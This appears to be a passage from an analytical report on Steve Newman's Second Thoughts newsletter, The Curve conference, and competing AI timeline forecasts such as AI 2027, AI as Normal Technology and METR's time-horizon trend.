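Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave a talk in 2025 on "jagged" AI, which is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem equally hard. She suggested that this unevenness might be permanent, because some work is hard to check, depends on context that is hard to give a machine, or involves opponents who fight back. Mowshowitz took this as mostly good news, since it could give society time to adapt.

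In 2026 Toner tried to define a "minimum viable superintelligence". Such a system would handle text, images and other kinds of input, work alone for long periods, and keep learning. Its abilities could still be jagged, and people might remain better at braiding a child's hair or teaching each other to dance. Toner doubted this would matter much if the system far surpassed everyone at many other tasks, worked much faster and could delegate to copies of itself. She thought building it would take no extraordinary breakthrough and that it might arrive in five to ten years.

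So the unevenness that in 2025 had seemed likely to slow progress was no longer very reassuring. Her definition of superintelligence is also less demanding than the usual one, which makes her forecast hard to compare with others. Someone could accept her date and still expect the stronger kind to take decades. Even so, many guests expected faster progress than she did, and Toner joked that "long timelines aren't what they used to be".

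The change in mood since 2025 fits the year's events, but the guests may also have been different. Neither Lambert, who had argued against a rapid takeoff in 2025, nor Kapoor was on the list of speakers published on the Golden Gate Institute for AI's conference site.

### Praise, and the distance to everyone else

Guests have praised The Curve lavishly, but the organisers collected much of that praise. After the 2025 conference, Second Thoughts asked a few of the 350 guests for their reflections and published them, adding bold for emphasis. People who had a dull weekend were less likely to be asked or to accept. Even Allen, who jokingly called the event "an incubator for ideological mutants", said he had enjoyed it.

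Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union leader, said that people from AI companies and civil society had given her dozens of concrete ideas, which she hoped to use in training for union members. Alexandra Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was surprised that people on the left and right shared her worries about how much AI assistants will know about their users. She asked whether those shared concerns could lead to shared solutions.

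In *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), a volunteer who had thought policy people were out of touch reported finding them much better informed than expected. The volunteer had helped run the sessions and so had some stake in the event. The account also suggests that socialising was the most valuable part, because people from opposing camps felt safe enough to let their guard down.

Second Thoughts also published criticism from Pariser, who wrote that many of the lab employees' ideas about the future of society were interesting but "ungrounded in any general sense of social dynamics, politics, or history". The complaint is serious because the conference brings technologists together with people who know about those subjects.

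Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that the guests' concerns might turn out to matter far more than a stock market crash, but that the distance between the guests and a public worried about an AI bubble "remains vast". Better conversations inside Lighthaven do little to close it. Clark had also urged the guests in his closing speech to tell far more people outside such venues what worried them, and then to listen. A year later, Pariser found that the public had begun to pay attention, but he credited the Hugging Face hack.

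## How Second Thoughts explains disagreements about AI

Steve Newman started Second Thoughts as a personal blog called "Am I Stronger Yet?". The name was a joke about learning from failure. In *About This Blog*, he wrote that if what doesn't kill us makes us stronger, he had had plenty of chances, because he had been writing bugs for almost half a century. He planned to write first about how capable AI was, where it was going, and how worried or excited people should be.

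Newman changed the name in the spring of 2025, when he announced the institute. On the newsletter's "about" page, he calls the daily flood of announcements, papers, policy proposals and quick takes "first thoughts". He wants Second Thoughts to come after people have reacted, and to sort out what their reactions have in common and which questions divide them. The older posts now appear under the new name too, so the institute's newsletter includes essays he wrote before it existed.

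According to the founding essay in Second Thoughts, the organisers study the subject before each convening so that they can steer the discussion towards a goal, and they publish the results whenever they can. When rivals have already published their arguments, Newman works from the texts, looking for the assumptions each forecast depends on. He has usually asked the forecasters to comment before he publishes.

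### What people do that AI could not

The founding essay illustrates the method with an early 2025 post from Second Thoughts, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* The post discussed the claim that AI would soon do everything people can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, had guessed that a model as good as a Nobel laureate in many fields would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Newman complained that people argued about when AI would match human abilities without describing those abilities. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, covered only what was easy to measure.

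He discussed the problem over dinner with a group that included a senior staff member at a leading lab, a university economist, the founder of a start-up that makes AI agents and a senior employee of an organisation that tests models. The group also included a venture capitalist, the head of a nonprofit focused on economic opportunity and a senior technologist from one of the five biggest technology companies.

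Newman's write-up describes four tasks that AI would probably do badly. One is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million in profit. The AI would have to choose a good idea, hire people and avoid swindlers. Another is planning a child's summer, which requires consulting friends and relatives, deciding when to follow up, and satisfying hundreds of constraints such as camp dates and age limits. The other two are writing a good blog post and working in technical support, where the product keeps changing and the AI must know when to ask for help.

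The post lists six abilities that AI lacked:

- Managing complexity: keeping the details of a large project in mind and ignoring the irrelevant ones.
- Metacognition: monitoring one's own progress and noticing when to change the plan.
- Learning and memory: picking up a new job, or a person's preferences, along the way.
- Using outside information: finding what matters in a mass of email or documents and judging how far to trust it.
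- Judgement: setting priorities and knowing when to push back.
- Creativity and insight: finding new ideas, good metaphors and stories that aren't trite.

The participants weren't sure how deep these gaps went. A model that writes dull conclusions might need a better prompt, an instruction to produce twenty insights and keep the best one, or a fundamentally new design. The participants broadly agreed only that learning and memory would be among the last barriers and would require "significant architectural advances".

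The post gives the participants' jobs but not their names, and it doesn't identify who dissented from the consensus, so readers can't ask the dissenters about it later. The guest list is also narrow for the subject. Newman names therapists, tutors, nurses and social workers among the people whose work AI would have to match, but the participants he lists all come from technology, economics, finance or nonprofits.

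In the comments, the writer Vaughn Tan argued that the group was wrong to start from lists of tasks and outputs, because they leave out "meaningmaking", his word for deciding what is good or worth doing, such as choosing one logo over another. Tan saw no way for AI to do this. If he is right, better benchmarks won't capture this work, because it consists of setting the standard that a benchmark would need.

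The post opens with a remark by Jack Morris that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it can reliably plan a weekend in Boston. Another reply came from a mathematician who was annoyed by the assumption that such a proof wouldn't take judgement, metacognition, learning and insight. The mathematician wrote that a human would need all of these to find a proof, though AI might succeed by brute force, as it did in chess.

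In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. By the mathematician's reasoning, AI had either gained much of what was on Newman's list or found a way to do without it. AI agents had also become much better at managing complexity, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The list therefore describes the AI of early 2025 better than the AI of late 2026.

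Newman's broader point holds up better. He argued that AI improves fastest where success is easy to measure. Mathematicians can check a proof, whereas what counts as a good summer depends on what a particular family wants. The proof also doesn't show whether an AI can learn a job over several months, which was the one thing the participants agreed would be hard.

### The comparison of four forecasts

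In the founding essay, Newman promised a post contrasting four views of the future: *AI 2027*, the Epoch AI interview, *AI as Normal Technology*, and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He went on to publish two posts on *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, but no similar post on the other two has turned up. The interview is the more serious omission, because its disagreement with *AI 2027* was what first puzzled him.

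Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* identifies four assumptions behind *AI 2027*: that AI will greatly speed up its own development, that it will become good at many kinds of work instead of a few, that it will do so inside the lab with little experience of the outside world, and that getting to the point where all this starts won't take much help from AI.

By the end of the scenario, AI research runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. Newman suggests one way AI researchers could reach that number: choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power. The factors 10, 5, 2 and 25 multiply to 2,500, and Newman thinks any one of them would be a remarkable achievement.

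The start is difficult too. The forecasters expected progress to be five times faster once AI could do all of a lab's coding. If AI does 80 per cent of an engineer's work, the engineer still has to do the remaining fifth and can produce at most five times as much. But progress also depends on computing power and data, so five times as much engineering speeds it up less than fivefold. To reach the forecast speed, AI would have to do well over 80 per cent of the research work or contribute something else, such as a better sense of which experiments to run.

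Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* does the same for *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI will transform society over decades. They divide progress into invention, products, adoption and slow changes to organisations and laws. Each step needs lessons from the later ones, so laboratories can't get far ahead of real-world use. Newman's example is Waymo, which rented a San Francisco car park for its idle self-driving cars. The cars honked at one another through the night, a problem nobody had anticipated in testing.

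Set side by side, the posts give four questions on which the forecasts differ:

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI become broadly capable without much real-world use? | Yes, through automated research and tests in the lab | No, most fields need feedback from real use |
| Does skill at coding carry over to other work? | Yes, large coding projects teach general judgement | Success at coding tests says little about real work |
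| Is there much room above human ability? | Yes, in every kind of intellectual work | Little in many areas, such as forecasting elections |
| Will people keep control? | They quickly give AI more autonomy | Markets and regulation keep people supervising |

Newman reduces the second forecast to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep humans in charge even when it is tempting not to. Narayanan and Kapoor partly recommend the future they describe, whereas *AI 2027* describes one its authors don't want. Someone could believe that AI companies will be reckless and still agree with everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about what those companies should do.

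That is useful to anyone who hasn't read both works, one of which is as long as a small book. But the rival authors have also done this themselves. On 12 November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) joined the *AI 2027* team in setting out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would mostly remain a normal tool until "strong AGI" arrived. They expected models to score near the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor also compared the two forecasts in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

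Newman's posts focus on what divides the two camps. The joint article, written by people from both camps, also shows how much they agree on. An outside writer lacks that joint authority but can explain more for beginners and ask about assumptions that neither camp had much reason to stress.

### Newman's own forecasts

Newman's view of the distant future has changed little. In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, published in February 2025 before the renaming, he argued that machines will eventually do anything people can, because people are machines made of atoms. The education writer Stephen Downes replied that the human brain might still be optimised for something, though we are far from knowing what. That December, Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* urged readers to prepare for profound change.

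He has been much less sure about the next few years. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025), he wrote that current AI wasn't AGI but that he didn't know why. Every missing ability he could name was debatable. ChatGPT, for example, already had a form of memory.

That autumn he tried to predict when software engineering would be fully automated. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* draws on two of his start-ups. He and two friends built the first version of Writely in about four months, roughly one person-year of work, and fixed problems as they came up. Scalyr took about 100 person-years. There he had to read a month of fault reports, see a pattern and find one change that would remove a whole class of faults. He doubts that the habits that worked at Writely would ever have developed into this skill, so he expects an AI that can manage projects of one person-year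 to struggle with larger ones.

He used a graph for the timing from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the testing organisation METR. METR timed human experts on a set of tasks and then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly two hours.

At 2,000 working hours a year, 100 person-years is 200,000 hours, or 100,000 times two hours. Going from two hours to 200,000 takes between 16 and 17 doublings. Newman used 16, which at seven months each gives a date of early 2035, and then added a few years for AI to go from completing half the tasks to full competence. If the doubling time had fallen to four months, as preliminary evidence suggested, full automation would come in the early 2030s. He warned readers not to take these dates too seriously,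 because they rested on a single graph.

A reader who researches language models replied that this was the wrong threshold for the most important question, which is when recursive self-improvement could begin. AI research projects usually last three or four months and rarely more than nine, so they should be easier to automate than software engineering as a whole. The reader expected that by 2028 AI would handle projects that take two or three researchers three to six months. One person-year of work is within that range and is ten doublings from two hours. On Newman's own trend lines, AI would reach it in 2031 or 2029, rather than at some unspecified point in the 2030s, and recursive self-improvement could begin without an AI that can build Scalyr.

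Within weeks, Newman was less confident. On 19 November, his *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described programmers who leave the direct work to AI and spend their time improving the tools that do it. Jesse Vincent, for example, had built a system that makes Anthropic's Claude ask questions, propose a design in short pieces, write a plan and test its code at each stage. He then used the system to add skills to itself. A team at Microsoft worked similarly under Sam Schillace, who had founded Writely with Newman.

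"My confidence is shaken, but not yet broken," Newman wrote. As far as he knew, the teams worked only on small, new projects and chose tasks that suited their tools. Their members were also exceptional people who might have done exceptional things without AI. He thought the practice would matter most if it became common in the frontier labs, but the few reports he had suggested that it hadn't. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading labs' code and doing a growing share of their research. Newman had also adopted the practice himself, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, he discussed the tools he was building.

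Newman's trend line soon looked slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, reports that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours in mid-January 2026. At one doubling every seven months, AI would have needed nine months to get from two hours to five, but Newman had published his estimate only a few months earlier. The two-hour starting figure may already have been out of date, which would explain some of the jump. METR (2026) cautioned that the true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5, and that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks.

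Even so, starting from five hours removes little more than one doubling and brings the 2035 date forward by less than a year. The date depends far more on the doubling time and the size of the final project, and Newman chose the project size himself.

Newman was too sceptical about research. OpenAI aimed to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and he wrote that this couldn't happen without a major breakthrough. He allowed for one-off successes, but his example was a few incremental advances by a Google DeepMind system. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a far bigger result than those, came sixteen months before OpenAI's deadline. It makes the 2028 goal much harder to dismiss, though it doesn't amount to the general, affordable researcher he had in mind.

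### An author with opinions of his own

Newman therefore takes a side in the dispute he is trying to explain. His main safeguard is to show drafts to people who disagree with him. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* commented on drafts of his post about their work, and Narayanan and Kapoor corrected errors in the other post. Lifland also gave feedback on the essay about large projects, in which Newman argues against timelines like Lifland's.

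Newman skipped this step in a spring 2026 post for Second Thoughts that compared events with *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and Lifland corrected him in the comments. He had applied a remark about AI propaganda to *AI 2027*, but it was about a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He had also taken a score of 17 per cent to mean that AI was speeding up AI research only 17 per cent as much as they had predicted. They explained that the score was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, and that the speed-up's growth was close to what they had expected.

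The second mistake happened to support Newman's own doubts about fast automation. He replied, "I should have reached out before publishing this", and added two corrections. The episode suggests that he can judge a dispute fairly when both sides see the draft, and that this check prevents mistakes better than good intentions do.

Lifland also found a problem in the reasoning. Newman had written that the fast and slow views "do not diverge" in their predictions until strong AGI, yet much of the post was about finding evidence that could distinguish them. If the predictions were identical until then, nobody could learn which view was right in time to act on it. Newman changed the wording to "do not diverge much".

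Lifland and Newman didn't settle what AI companies' revenue shows. Lifland thought its rapid growth was stronger evidence than anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI. Newman answered that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, around $60 billion a year, was extraordinary for such a young technology but low for models with such high benchmark scores, which suggested that real obstacles remained. Another reader objected that Newman had made it too easy for the slow view to be judged correct, since AI could spread slowly and fall short of superhuman ability yet still be nothing like a normal technology.

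The institute distances itself more clearly from guests' policy proposals. When it introduced Leicht's essay arguing for a deal between safety advocates and accelerationists, it noted that it was "not endorsing specific policy proposals". Newman's forecasts carry no similar note, although he chairs the institute and publishes them in its newsletter.
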